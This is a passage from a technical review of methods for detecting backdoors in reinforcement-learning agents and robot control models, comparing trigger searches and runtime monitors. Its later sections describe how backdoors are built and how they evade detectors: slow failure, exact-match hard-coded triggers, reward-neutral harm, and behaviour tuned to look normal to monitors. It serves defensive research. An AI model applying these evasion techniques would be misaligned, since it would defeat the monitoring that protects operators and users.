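Tree search has to return to an earlier state to try a different action, while PolicyCleanse only has to restart the game from its seed. MuJoCo can save and restore the positions and velocities of both bodies, but a Trojan agent built as an LSTM also has a memory. If the defender restored the bodies without the memory, the agent would lose track of the part of the trigger it had already seen. Plan2Cleanse's formal model avoids this problem by treating the trigger's activation as part of the state. A real program has to save the agent's memory as well, and a supplier who provides only an interface that returns actions may not allow that.

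Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem, because they received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They restarted the simulator and replayed the same random numbers, which always led back to the same state. A defender can do the same by restarting the game from its seed and repeating the opponent's earlier actions. The agent then rebuilds its memory as it plays. This requires a target that responds identically each time, so it fails if the target picks its actions at random and the defender can't control the random numbers.

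Replaying adds at most nine steps per episode for a humanoid and 59 for an ant. If every episode starts from the beginning and runs to the full depth of the search, 1,000 episodes take 10,000 steps for a humanoid and 60,000 for an ant, plus any steps spent checking candidates. PolicyCleanse takes 60,000 steps for a humanoid and 90,000 for an ant over the same number of episodes. Tree search can therefore still take fewer steps without a simulator that restores saved states, as long as the simulation is repeatable.

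Tree search is poorly suited to a physical robot or a live network, because nobody can put either back into exactly the same state. Because PPO averages over many slightly different episodes, a probing policy could in principle still learn on such systems, but more slowly.

If the defender can save states, a search can also start in the middle of a game. This is useful for finding backdoors like the one in BACKDOORL's version of Sumo, which responded best about 60 steps into a game, long after PolicyCleanse's performing phase ends.

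### Learned policies and tree search in stress testing

The choice between a learned policy and tree search arose in adaptive stress testing before anyone applied either to backdoors. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, while the system under test responds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box and allows either tree search or reinforcement learning to run the search.

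Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, then a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They gave tree search and random sampling the same computing time on 100 encounters between two aircraft. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none. With three aircraft, 1,000 iterations of tree search found a near-collision in 25 of 100 encounters.

When a simulation ends without a near-collision, Lee and colleagues' reward includes a penalty that depends on how far apart the aircraft were. The search can then distinguish attempts that almost caused a near-collision from those that were far from causing one, which they say can greatly speed up the search. PolicyCleanse uses a fixed penalty of −1,000 for ants, but it could instead use one that shrinks as the target's reward approaches the threshold.

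*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that, in tests on self-driving cars, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, and found them more efficiently. Plan2Cleanse reports the opposite ranking, so tree search is not always better for finding failures.

The difference in aims may explain this. A stress test keeps looking for a more probable failure after it finds the first one, and policy training is good at that kind of gradual improvement. A backdoor search can stop at the first sequence that works. Plan2Cleanse also samples near its best actions, whereas the tree search of Lee and colleagues picks new branches at random. If the tests on cars used a tree search like theirs, the learned policy may have done better partly because it could refine a promising action.

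*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) reports that the earlier learned version of stress testing had to train a new policy for each set of initial conditions, just as PolicyCleanse does for each environment seed. Plan2Cleanse also has to start again for each seed, by building a new tree, but it needs fewer seeds.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version of their method, which could help to distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness. It runs two systems through the same scenario and rewards the search only when one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, it found ten in which ACAS X allowed a near-collision that the older system, TCAS, avoided, and 22 when the roles were reversed.

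A defender could run the target agent and an independently trained agent in two copies of the same game, and search for opponent movements that defeat only the target. This would exclude weaknesses that both agents share, so the defender would not have to test for them afterwards. The defender would need a second agent they trust, and each episode would take twice as many steps. The search could still flag a natural weakness that only the target has.

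## Can a backdoor be detected without searching for its trigger?

Trained probing policies and tree search look for a trigger before anyone uses the agent. A monitor instead watches the agent during use and raises an alarm when the agent's behaviour stops looking normal, so the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is or how long it lasts.

A search tests whether an agent has any trigger, while a monitor checks whether the agent is behaving abnormally now. Guo and colleagues built PolicyCleanse, which searches, to give one verdict on a whole agent, which a buyer needs when deciding whether to accept it. A monitor may raise no alarm for years, until an attacker uses the trigger, and the alarm then helps only if a person or a backup controller has time to take over. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in Plan2Cleanse, which they offer both as a safety check before deployment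 and as a safeguard during use.

Natural weaknesses are less of a problem for a monitor than for a trigger search, because the operator should step in when a humanoid is about to collapse, whether or not somebody planted the cause.

### How PolicyGuard measures unfamiliar behaviour

Guo and Huang presented PolicyGuard at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Junfeng Guo is the first author of both PolicyGuard and PolicyCleanse. The method works in four steps:

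1. Record 20,000 episodes of ordinary play in an environment without triggers, with up to 200 steps in each.
2. Train a recurrent network, which reads a game one step at a time, to compress the observations and actions so far into a short list of numbers.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to these summaries.
4. During use, summarise the current game in the same way and raise an alarm if the Gaussian process is too uncertain about it.

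A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown quantity at a new point from its known values at similar points. It also gives each estimate a variance, which is small near the known points and large far from them. In PolicyGuard, the quantity is the episode's final reward, but the alarm uses only the variance, to measure how much the current step differs from recorded play.

The similarity between two summaries h and h′ is

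k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² ÷ 2γ²)

which is 1 for identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. Comparing each new step with millions of recorded ones would be slow, so the model represents them by a few hundred typical points, called inducing points. The uncertainty score is

U = k(h, h) − k_hZ K_ZZ⁻¹ k_Zh + k_hZ K_ZZ⁻¹ Σ K_ZZ⁻¹ k_Zh

where k_hZ lists the similarity of h to each inducing point (k_Zh is the same list as a column), K_ZZ holds the similarities among the inducing points, and Σ is the model's remaining uncertainty about their values. The formula starts from complete uncertainty, subtracts what the inducing points reveal about h, and adds back the uncertainty about the inducing points themselves.

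With one inducing point and Σ = 0.035, the formula simplifies to U = 1 − 0.965k². A step at the inducing point then scores 0.035, about the level Guo and Huang report for normal play. A step at distance γ scores 0.65, and one at 2γ scores 0.98.

The model also compares whole episodes, but a monitor has to score a game that is still going on, so PolicyGuard completes the unfinished game with the endings of recorded episodes. At step 30, for example, it joins the 30 real steps to steps 31 to 200 of a recorded game, computes the variance at step 30, and repeats this with many other recordings. The final score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, so a few badly matched endings have little effect. PolicyGuard performed best with more than 64 endings.

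The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Guo and Huang show that the variance of a normal step approaches zero as the number of recorded episodes grows. They also try to prove that backdoor steps have a higher variance on average, but they assume that these steps lie farther from the inducing points, which is most of what needs proving. Even with that assumption, the proof fails because being farther from every inducing point does not guarantee a higher variance. For example, with inducing points at (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0) and γ = 1, the point (1.2, 0) is farther from both than (0, 1) is, but its variance without the Σ term is 0.42, compared with 0.63 for (0, 1).

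### How well PolicyGuard ranks single steps

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on 10,000 single steps, drawn evenly from clean and Trojan agents. They used only the first four steps after activation from each Trojan game. They had found that an activated agent needs at least seven bad steps to fail in the Atari games and ten in the MuJoCo games, so an alarm within four steps would leave some time to intervene.

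An AUROC of 0.859 means that a randomly chosen backdoor step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step about 86% of the time. The table gives the results on two-player games for ordinary backdoors, which the attacker trains into the agent's network. Guo and Huang also tested hard-coded backdoors, which switch to a separate failing policy. SHINE, a method from 2024, looks for the steps that best explain an agent's result and needs the complete episode.

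| Game | PolicyGuard | SHINE | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run To Goal, ants | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.617 |
| Run To Goal, humanoids | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.708 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.796 | 0.718 |

PolicyGuard did better than SHINE in every game except the one with ants, even though SHINE had access to each episode's outcome. The ants result is uncertain. In a separate test with triggers of 5 to 20 steps, Guo and Huang report an AUROC above 0.85 for the ants game at every trigger length, which is hard to reconcile with PolicyGuard's 0.766 in the comparison with SHINE.

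On three Atari games with patch triggers, PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 and SHINE 0.819. STRIP, a detector from image classification that disturbs the input and checks how the output changes, did better at 0.900. But STRIP needs the probability the agent gives to each action, while PolicyGuard needs only the action the agent takes.

The low score for PolicyCleanse is weak evidence of how well it finds backdoors, because Guo and colleagues designed it to judge whole agents, not single steps. Guo and Huang ran its public code but do not explain how they turned the output into a score. A defender could use PolicyCleanse to reject an agent before deployment without knowing at which step a backdoor becomes active.

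The test also leaves some doubt about what PolicyGuard detects. The normal steps came from clean agents and the backdoor steps from Trojan agents, so part of the score could reflect general differences between the two kinds of agent. Part could also reflect timing. The trigger had a 20% chance of starting at each step, so 97% of triggers would start within the first 16 steps, whereas the normal steps could come from anywhere in a game. A stricter test would compare steps from the same Trojan agent before and after activation. It would also show the trigger to clean agents, since an opponent's strange movements might raise the variance even if the agent doesn't react to them.

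False alarms are a practical problem at this level of accuracy. Guo and Huang give false-alarm rates only for Q-Inception, a newer attack they tested on two Atari games. PolicyGuard caught 75% of the backdoor steps in one game and 80% in the other, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the normal steps. At that rate, a clean 200-step episode would produce about 20 false alarms. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but with only seven to ten steps before failure, waiting would use up much of that time.

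### BehaviorGuard's drift score

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2026, looks only at the agent's action probabilities. The defender first records clean runs and calculates the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability of each action k. At step t, when the agent gives action k the probability p_t,k, the drift score is

BDS_t = ½ × Σ ((p_t,k − μ_k) ÷ σ_k)², summed over all the actions

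(The published formula also adds a tiny constant to σ_k to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose an agent has three actions, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | Baseline mean | Baseline standard deviation | Ordinary step | Suspicious step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Stay | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

On the ordinary step, the first two probabilities are half a standard deviation from their means and the third is at its mean, so the score is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.25. On the suspicious step, the probability of going left is 4 standard deviations below its mean, the second probability is at its mean, and the probability of staying is 8 standard deviations above its mean, so the score is ½ × (16 + 0 + 64) = 40.

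One high drift score may be a fluke, so BehaviorGuard bases its verdict on a whole run, using the average drift score and a tail statistic, which is the share of steps with rare scores. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, whose height shows how common each score is. A score is rare if the curve's height at that score is below a cutoff, which Yu and colleagues set at the 5th percentile of the heights in clean runs.

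Each of the two statistics is then expressed as a number of standard deviations above its clean average:

combined score = (z_drift + z_tail) ÷ √2

If the average drift is 3 standard deviations above normal and the tail statistic is 2 above, the combined score is 5 ÷ √2, or about 3.5. BehaviorGuard flags a run if its combined score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores in clean runs, so it also flags about 5% of clean runs.

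The drift score can miss a backdoor because it compares each step with an average over the whole game and ignores the agent's situation. For example, an agent might always be certain of its choice and take each of three actions equally often. Each action's probability is then 1 on a third of the steps and 0 on the rest, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Every step scores exactly 1.5, whichever action the agent takes, so a trigger that makes it turn left at the edge of a cliff does not change the score for that step. The method therefore suits agents whose probabilities vary within a fairly narrow range.

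### Detection in two-player games

Yu and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.90 in the Atari games. The method needed a further statistic for two-player games, where a clean agent's behaviour varies more because it depends on the opponent. Trojan agents' drift scores were more spread out than those of clean agents in Breakout, but more tightly clustered in Sumo. Yu and colleagues attribute the tight clustering to the fixed strategy that the attack imposes. A test that flags only unusually large drift could miss Trojan agents like those in Sumo.

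The added statistic is the density change rate, which measures how much the height of the curve changes from one step to the next. Yu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game:

| Game | AUC without the change rate | AUC with the change rate alone | AUC of the full method | Triggered episodes caught at 1% false alarms, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 92% |
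| Sumo, humanoids | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 88% |
| Run To Goal, ants | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 90% |

The change rate alone did better than the drift and tail statistics combined, so most of the detection in these games may not come from the size of the drift.

These AUCs are higher than PolicyGuard's, but BehaviorGuard can use a whole episode, while PolicyGuard had to classify single steps soon after activation. Evidence accumulates over an episode, so a much weaker signal per step could still produce an AUC of 0.97.

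It is also unclear how BehaviorGuard calculates its score in these games. The published algorithm takes the probability of each action as input, but actions in these games are continuous, so they can't be listed with a probability for each. Yu and colleagues may divide each joint's range into intervals or use some other substitute, and the choice could affect the results.

### Does the drift show without a trigger?

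Yu and colleagues claim in the BehaviorGuard paper that a Trojan agent's action probabilities are distorted even when no trigger is present. They argue that an agent trained for two conflicting tasks has to keep its probabilities slightly biased so that the backdoor activates reliably. If they are right, a defender could identify a Trojan agent from ordinary play before deployment, without searching for its trigger.

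Whether that works depends on where the baseline comes from. If the defender calculates μ_k and σ_k from the suspect agent's own play without a trigger, each squared deviation averages exactly 1 over those runs, so the average drift score is half the number of actions for any agent, clean or Trojan. The baseline already includes any bias the backdoor causes, so later runs without a trigger will also look normal, and only activating the backdoor can produce an unusual score.

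The defender would need a baseline from a clean agent to see a permanent bias, but in this setting has only the suspect policy. A defender with a trusted agent for the same game would have much less reason to use the suspect one. Two clean agents can also differ in their action probabilities because their training started from different random numbers, so the defender would need several clean agents to know how much difference is normal.

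Yu and colleagues support the claim by comparing the drift scores of several clean and several Trojan policies per task. But the detection results in the two-player games come from triggered episodes. A direct test would measure the AUC for distinguishing Trojan agents that never encounter a trigger from clean agents that were not used to set the baseline.

### Detectors that read the agent's network

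A defender who has the agent's parameters can monitor the network directly. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tried this on triggers made from ordinary parts of the game. Their agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the lava squares form a cross, the backdoor activates and the agent walks into the lava. Without the trigger, both the clean and the backdoored agent succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes.

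To build the detector, Vyas and colleagues recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and noted the range containing the middle 96% of each neuron's values. During use, the detector counts the activations outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. On an ordinary step, about two or three of the 64 neurons (4%) would be outside. The detector caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

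Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because Vyas and colleagues compared nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm levels each and reported the best. A defender with no triggered episodes could not choose the best setting this way. Most of the nine sets had AUCs above 0.95, though, so the finding does not depend on one lucky setting.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, only about one alarm in 34 will be real. This may be acceptable if each alarm briefly slows a vehicle, but not if it stops a factory.

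In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use a policy network's internals to decide whether the policy has a backdoor. They look for discrepancies in how it evaluates its observations when choosing an action. Vyas and colleagues explain that the method uses Jacobian matrices, which record how much each output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A part of the observation with unusual influence may be where a trigger would appear. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger or wait for an attacker to use it.

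The method did very well in TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUC of 1.00 for the team from the research institute SRI, which included Acharya, in both reinforcement learning rounds. Both rounds used lava grids. Acharya and colleagues report that detection also works in new environments and with modified networks. That would be unusual, since Reese and colleagues found that a technique developed for one type of AI often fails on another. A small grid is also much simpler than a humanoid with 17 continuous actions.

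The main obstacle is the number of example agents needed. Vyas and colleagues report that the TrojAI challenge supplied 300 agents for training and testing detectors, which they consider impractical for ordinary users. Their own agents took 60 million frames each to train, so 300 would take 18 billion. A large testing organisation might spread that training over many checks, but a company that buys one agent could not.

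### Newer monitors for robots

Two monitors from the second half of 2026 protect vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but the detection problem is much the same. Both monitors read the model's internals and use clean runs to set their alarm thresholds.

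*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertain the model is about each region of the image at each layer of the network. In clean runs the uncertainty varies across the scene, while a trigger makes it nearly uniform in the later layers. When this pattern appears, the monitor covers small regions of the image and checks which one restores a normal score. This is a small search for the trigger, but it starts only after an alarm, when the trigger is already in view. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to visual triggers that occupy a small part of the image.

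*TMT* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the model's internal representation of its input resembles those from clean runs and whether it changes from layer to layer in the usual way. The paper fits the monitor to three simulated tasks and tests it on seven others, alongside TrustVLA and nine other detectors. The false-alarm rates below are the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm.

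| Attack | Effect of the trigger | TrustVLA: caught | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: caught | TMT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The task fails | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 18.0% | 50.9% | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 0.4% | 0.4% | 73.6% | 0% |

GoBA is hard to detect because each movement it causes, such as reaching for an object, can also occur in harmless runs. On average, the TMT monitor raised its first alarm as soon as the trigger appeared for BadVLA, 0.3 decisions later for GoBA, and 5.7 decisions later for DropVLA, by which time the gripper may already have dropped its load.

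Many monitors become unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. LogpZO, a monitor designed to predict robot failures, caught 99.6% of GoBA runs when its clean examples covered all the tasks. On new tasks, it caught 0.3% and raised false alarms in 41% of harmless runs. PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard face the same risk. Guo and Huang acknowledge that the deployment environment may differ from the test environment, and Yu and colleagues say that a new opponent may require a new baseline.

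The TMT monitor also needs more than clean examples to reach these figures. It selects a layer to watch after catching an attack on a familiar task, and that layer provides most of the detection on new tasks. For DropVLA, the check on input representations alone caught only 15.2% of runs on new tasks. An operator whose first attack comes during an unfamiliar task would therefore have much weaker protection. *TMT* also describes its comparison as post-hoc, so the results need confirmation on new attacks.

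The detector did better in a test on a real robot arm, where it caught every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. But the percentages reported for the other detectors imply that the test had only about 60 harmless runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. Random network distillation, a much simpler detector from 2018, matched this result, so the test was probably too easy to separate good monitors from ordinary ones.

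### The hidden cost in samples

None of these monitors trains a probing policy, but all of them need data. PolicyGuard uses 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, or at most 4 million environment steps. In the single-player games, Yu and colleagues used 1,000 baseline episodes of up to 2,000 steps for BehaviorGuard, or at most 2 million steps, and 10,000 such episodes for SHINE, or at most 20 million.

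| Method | Preparation for one agent | Environment steps | What the defender must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 20,000 ordinary episodes | Up to 4 million | Observations, actions and rewards |
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 ordinary episodes | Up to 2 million | Action probabilities |
| Activation monitoring | 10,000 ordinary episodes | Depends on episode length | The network's activations |
| PolicyCleanse, weak humanoid backdoor | 11 seeds | Up to 1.3 million | The target's rewards and falls |
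| Plan2Cleanse, humanoid | 1 seed | About 10,000, plus checks | Rewards and falls, with a repeatable simulator |

Monitoring therefore does not save samples on humanoids. PolicyGuard's limit of 4 million steps is about three times PolicyCleanse's budget for a weak backdoor and 400 times the basic number of steps for one tree search. PolicyGuard needs fewer steps than PolicyCleanse only for weak backdoors in ants, where PolicyCleanse takes up to 6.8 million. Still, 4 million steps are less than 1% of those needed to train an agent of this kind.

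The steps are also easier to collect. The agent only has to play normally, so every episode can run in parallel and nobody has to design a reward for an opponent. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on policies they had not used to fit the model, which suggests that one fitted model might serve several agents for the same game. This would reduce the number of steps needed per agent. However, Guo and Huang did not measure how performance changes as the agents become less alike.

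However, some opponents recorded during ordinary play may activate the backdoor by accident, as with PolicyCleanse's reference runs for ants, and the monitor may later classify the resulting failures as normal. The defender should at least inspect the recorded games that the agent lost unusually quickly.

A monitor also requires computation for as long as the agent is in use. With 64 recorded endings of up to 200 steps, PolicyGuard may have to run about 12,700 additional steps through its recurrent network to score one step near the start of a game. These steps don't require a simulator, and a graphics card can process the endings together, but a small robot may not have a graphics card available.

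A search needs more steps to find a rarer trigger, but the number of steps a monitor needs does not depend on rarity. PolicyGuard would need the same 4 million steps for a backdoor that responds to only one exact sequence as for any other. A search would almost certainly miss that backdoor, but PolicyGuard could still raise an alarm once the attacker performed the sequence.

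## Which backdoors escape which detectors?

Every detector so far relies on some side effect of a backdoor: the agent fails quickly, it reacts to movements close to the trigger, it loses reward, or its actions look unusual. A backdoor that lacks one of these side effects can escape the detectors that rely on that effect. Attackers have removed some of these side effects, though this usually weakened the attack. Results from cryptography suggest that an attacker could in principle defeat every black-box search for a trigger, but not necessarily a monitor that watches the agent after the trigger appears.

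### Agents that fail slowly

PolicyCleanse gives the target 50 steps to collapse, so an agent that collapses later can pass. Guo and colleagues tested this weakness with their adaptive attack, which makes the agent's failure milder until the search no longer finds a trigger. The resulting agents escaped detection in all four games, although the test covered only one agent per game.

Escaping detection reduced the attack's efficacy by more than 19.6% in every environment, compared with the ordinary BACKDOORL attack over 500 games. In three of the four environments (Run To Goal with ants, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo), the agent failed about as often as a benign one. The agents also failed 14% to 59% more slowly. A humanoid that used to lose Run To Goal after 54 steps would therefore lose after 62 to 86 instead, beyond the 60 steps that PolicyCleanse simulates. Slow failure weakens the attack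 partly because the LSTM's memory of the trigger fades before the failure is complete.

Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers would have little incentive to use BACKDOORL or its variants against PolicyCleanse. That is convincing for the three games in which the backdoor became almost useless, but less so for Run To Goal with humanoids, where it seems to have kept more of its effect. Comparing the weakened backdoor with ordinary BACKDOORL is also the wrong test of incentive if the attacker's buyers run PolicyCleanse. They would reject the ordinary Trojan agent, so the attacker would gain more from a weaker backdoor that escapes detection.

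They also argue that a slow failure gives people more time to notice and take control. This is true if somebody is watching closely, but a gradual decline may also be harder than a sudden collapse to tell apart from ordinary bad play. A mild failure may also be enough for an attacker, such as someone who wants a trading agent to lose a little money on cue.

The defender could respond by changing the length of the wait. The simulated attacker tuned the backdoor against PolicyCleanse's default settings, and a wait of unpredictable length would be harder to tune against. Guo and colleagues tested waits of at most 60 steps, so it is unclear how well longer ones would work. They acknowledge that more advanced attacks might escape detection without becoming less effective.

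### Triggers that must match exactly

Both PolicyCleanse and tree search work best when sequences close to the trigger also have some effect, a property called trigger smoothness. Backdoors that a network learned from examples tend to have this property, but hard-coded backdoors need not. To hard-code a backdoor, the attacker leaves the clean policy unchanged, adds a separate failing policy, and writes an if-statement that switches to it when the trigger appears.

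Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard and other detectors on both kinds of backdoor. The table gives the average AUROC for classifying single steps. The first three rows cover four two-player games and the rest cover three Atari games.

| Detector | Games | Learned backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Two-player | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | Two-player | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | Two-player | 0.859 | 0.878 |
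| Neural Cleanse (black-box version for hard-coded) | Atari | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| STRIP | Atari | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP | Atari | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| SHINE | Atari | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| PolicyGuard | Atari | 0.856 | 0.868 |

PolicyCleanse performed at about chance level in every two-player game, with scores between 0.502 and 0.506. Guo and Huang explain that hard-coded backdoors bypass the learned parameters, so detectors that rely on gradients or optimisation are ineffective against them.

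This explanation does not fit PolicyCleanse, which never reads the target's parameters and so cannot distinguish an if-statement from a network that behaves identically. The black-box version of Neural Cleanse does not read parameters either, and it also scored 0.500. STRIP does not optimise anything, and neither does SCALE-UP, a similar detector that scales the image's pixel values.

A likelier cause is that a near match to the trigger has no effect on a hard-coded backdoor. This is an inference, since Guo and Huang say only that the switch activates when the trigger is present, not how close the match must be. But it would account for all four failures. If only an exact match works, the probing policy gets no signal that it is close to the trigger. Disturbing or scaling an image would also break the trigger, so the agent would return to normal play when tested with STRIP or SCALE-UP. SHINE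 and PolicyGuard do not need near matches to have an effect because they examine steps at which the backdoor is already active.

Researchers could test the two explanations by loosening the if-statement so that approximate matches also activate the backdoor, while leaving the learned parameters unchanged. PolicyCleanse's score should rise if it fails for lack of near misses, but stay at chance if it fails because the backdoor bypasses the parameters. The same experiment would be useful for Plan2Cleanse, because its tree search makes good use of a rare success but has no signal to guide it if every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues tested Plan2Cleanse only on learned backdoors.

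PolicyGuard and SHINE did slightly better on hard-coded backdoors than on learned ones, probably because a hard-coded switch between two policies changes the behaviour more abruptly. An LSTM trained to imitate both policies can blend them.

Anyone who can read the program can find the if-statement in a hard-coded backdoor, a weakness that BACKDOORL uses imitation learning to remove. A hard-coded backdoor is therefore most practical for a supplier who gives buyers an interface but no code. These buyers can use only black-box methods, and an exact trigger defeats the ones that search for triggers.

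### Harm that does not show up in the reward

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both search for sequences that lower the target's reward. A backdoor that serves the attacker without lowering the reward would escape both. For example, a trigger might make a warehouse robot deliver parcels to the wrong bay as quickly as it normally delivers them to the right one. If the reward counts deliveries regardless of the bay, it would not drop.

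Yu and colleagues warn that rewards may appear normal while a backdoor is active. They cite *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024; presented at ICML 2025), but the attack in that paper keeps rewards normal during training, which is a different matter. Earlier attacks such as TrojDRL taught the agent its backdoor by inserting extreme rewards into the training data. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the inserted rewards ranged from −5 to +6. A victim could find them by checking for impossible values, or largely disable the attack by clipping all rewards to the normal range.

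Rathbun and colleagues showed that an attacker who tampers with the agent's recorded experience can stay within the normal range. At the higher of two poisoning rates, in five of seven environments, their agents took the attacker's chosen action every time they saw the trigger. In the other two, they did so 93% of the time in a network-defence task and 62% in a simulated motorway merge. Performance without the trigger stayed close to normal.

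Checks on the training rewards do not detect this attack, but PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse and the monitors do not use such checks. The agent's reward can still fall once the trigger appears. In the motorway task, the trigger makes the car merge to the right, and the return drops sharply when the car hits another vehicle. In Breakout, the trigger makes the player stand still, which often does no harm for several steps, so a short activation might not affect the score. How visible the harm is therefore depends on the task, the chosen action and when the attacker uses it.

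PolicyCleanse cannot find this backdoor because the trigger is a mark in the observation. PolicyGuard can detect it during use. Guo and Huang measured AUROCs of 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout, about the same as for TrojDRL.

### Searching for events instead of low reward

A defender who suspects a reward-neutral backdoor can define harm by events instead of reward. PolicyCleanse already does this in part, since its test for humanoids is whether the target falls. But the target's reward still guides the probing policy during the performing phase, so the defender would have to replace that signal too. A graded signal would work better than a yes-or-no one. For the warehouse robot, it could be the distance between each parcel and its correct bay.

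Plan2Cleanse is easier to adapt, because its score can come from any quantity the simulator reports. It also kept finding triggers when the only reward came at the last step, so a single event at the end may sometimes be enough to guide the search. Its method for image patches needs no reward, so it could expose a reward-neutral patch that is already on the screen. A random search also works with any event, but only for backdoors that are easy to activate by accident.

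With any of these methods, the defender has to think of the harmful event beforehand. For example, a search for parcels delivered to the wrong bay will not find a backdoor that makes a robot film its surroundings for the attacker. The defender also has to check how often clean agents cause the same event, because natural weaknesses can also lead to falls and misdeliveries.

### What BehaviorGuard's recovery figures measure

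Yu and colleagues compared BehaviorGuard with BIRD and SHINE, two defences that reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the agent, on attacks that keep training rewards within normal limits. They measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored:

recovery = (score with defence − score under attack) ÷ (clean score − score under attack)

A value of 1 means that the agent plays as well under attack as a clean one does without it.

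| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
| Reward-constrained attack | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |

BIRD lost about a quarter of its recovery and SHINE about a third, while BehaviorGuard, which does not use rewards, lost none. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack suppressing the reward anomalies that BIRD and SHINE use to identify the trigger.

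The recovery figures cannot show how any of these defences would handle a truly reward-neutral backdoor. The formula divides by the performance lost to the attack, so it makes sense only for attacks that lower the score. For the warehouse robot, the clean score and the score under attack would be equal, so the recovery would be undefined. The figures also measure repair, and a defence can restore the score without correctly identifying which runs contained a trigger.

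### Bad behaviour that looks normal

Monitors can detect a backdoor only if the activated agent behaves unusually, but they don't require a fast failure, a smooth trigger or a loss of reward. An attacker could try to evade them with harmful behaviour that stays close to normal.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against two such attackers. The first attacked humanoid agents in Run To Goal and You Shall Not Pass. It replaced the failing behaviour with one that PolicyGuard scored as normal, then trained the agent to produce it after a trigger. When the usual 20% of games were poisoned, the trigger had no effect. The backdoor worked only when more than 40% were poisoned, but the agent then played noticeably worse without the trigger, and its uncertainty scores after the trigger were well above normal.

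The second attacker designed an image patch for Breakout to keep the uncertainty low. PolicyGuard still reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.869 in the main test. Guo and Huang suggest that the patch suited only the model it was designed against, and that the agent's bad actions soon led to unusual observations whatever the patch looked like.

These results are encouraging, but the attackers were at a disadvantage. Each optimised the attack against one fitted model, which Guo and Huang then updated before measuring detection. In the PolicyCleanse experiment, by contrast, the attacker could rerun the defence after every change to the agent. The defences of the Go programs also worked only until the attacker could train again. A harder test of PolicyGuard would let the attacker refit the monitor in each round.

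BehaviorGuard has not been tested against attackers who deliberately minimise drift, which Yu and colleagues leave to future work. This gap matters because the drift score can miss an ordinary action taken at the wrong moment, such as turning left at the edge of a cliff.

Staying within normal behaviour probably restricts an attacker more in some tasks than in others. A running humanoid has to move strangely in order to fall, so the restriction is severe there. In Frogger, Rathbun and colleagues note that moving down, an ordinary action, can immediately fail the task if done at the wrong time. The robot attack GoBA is hard to detect for the same reason. A monitor needs to judge whether an action suits the situation. PolicyGuard is better placed to do this than BehaviorGuard because it also considers observations.

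### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

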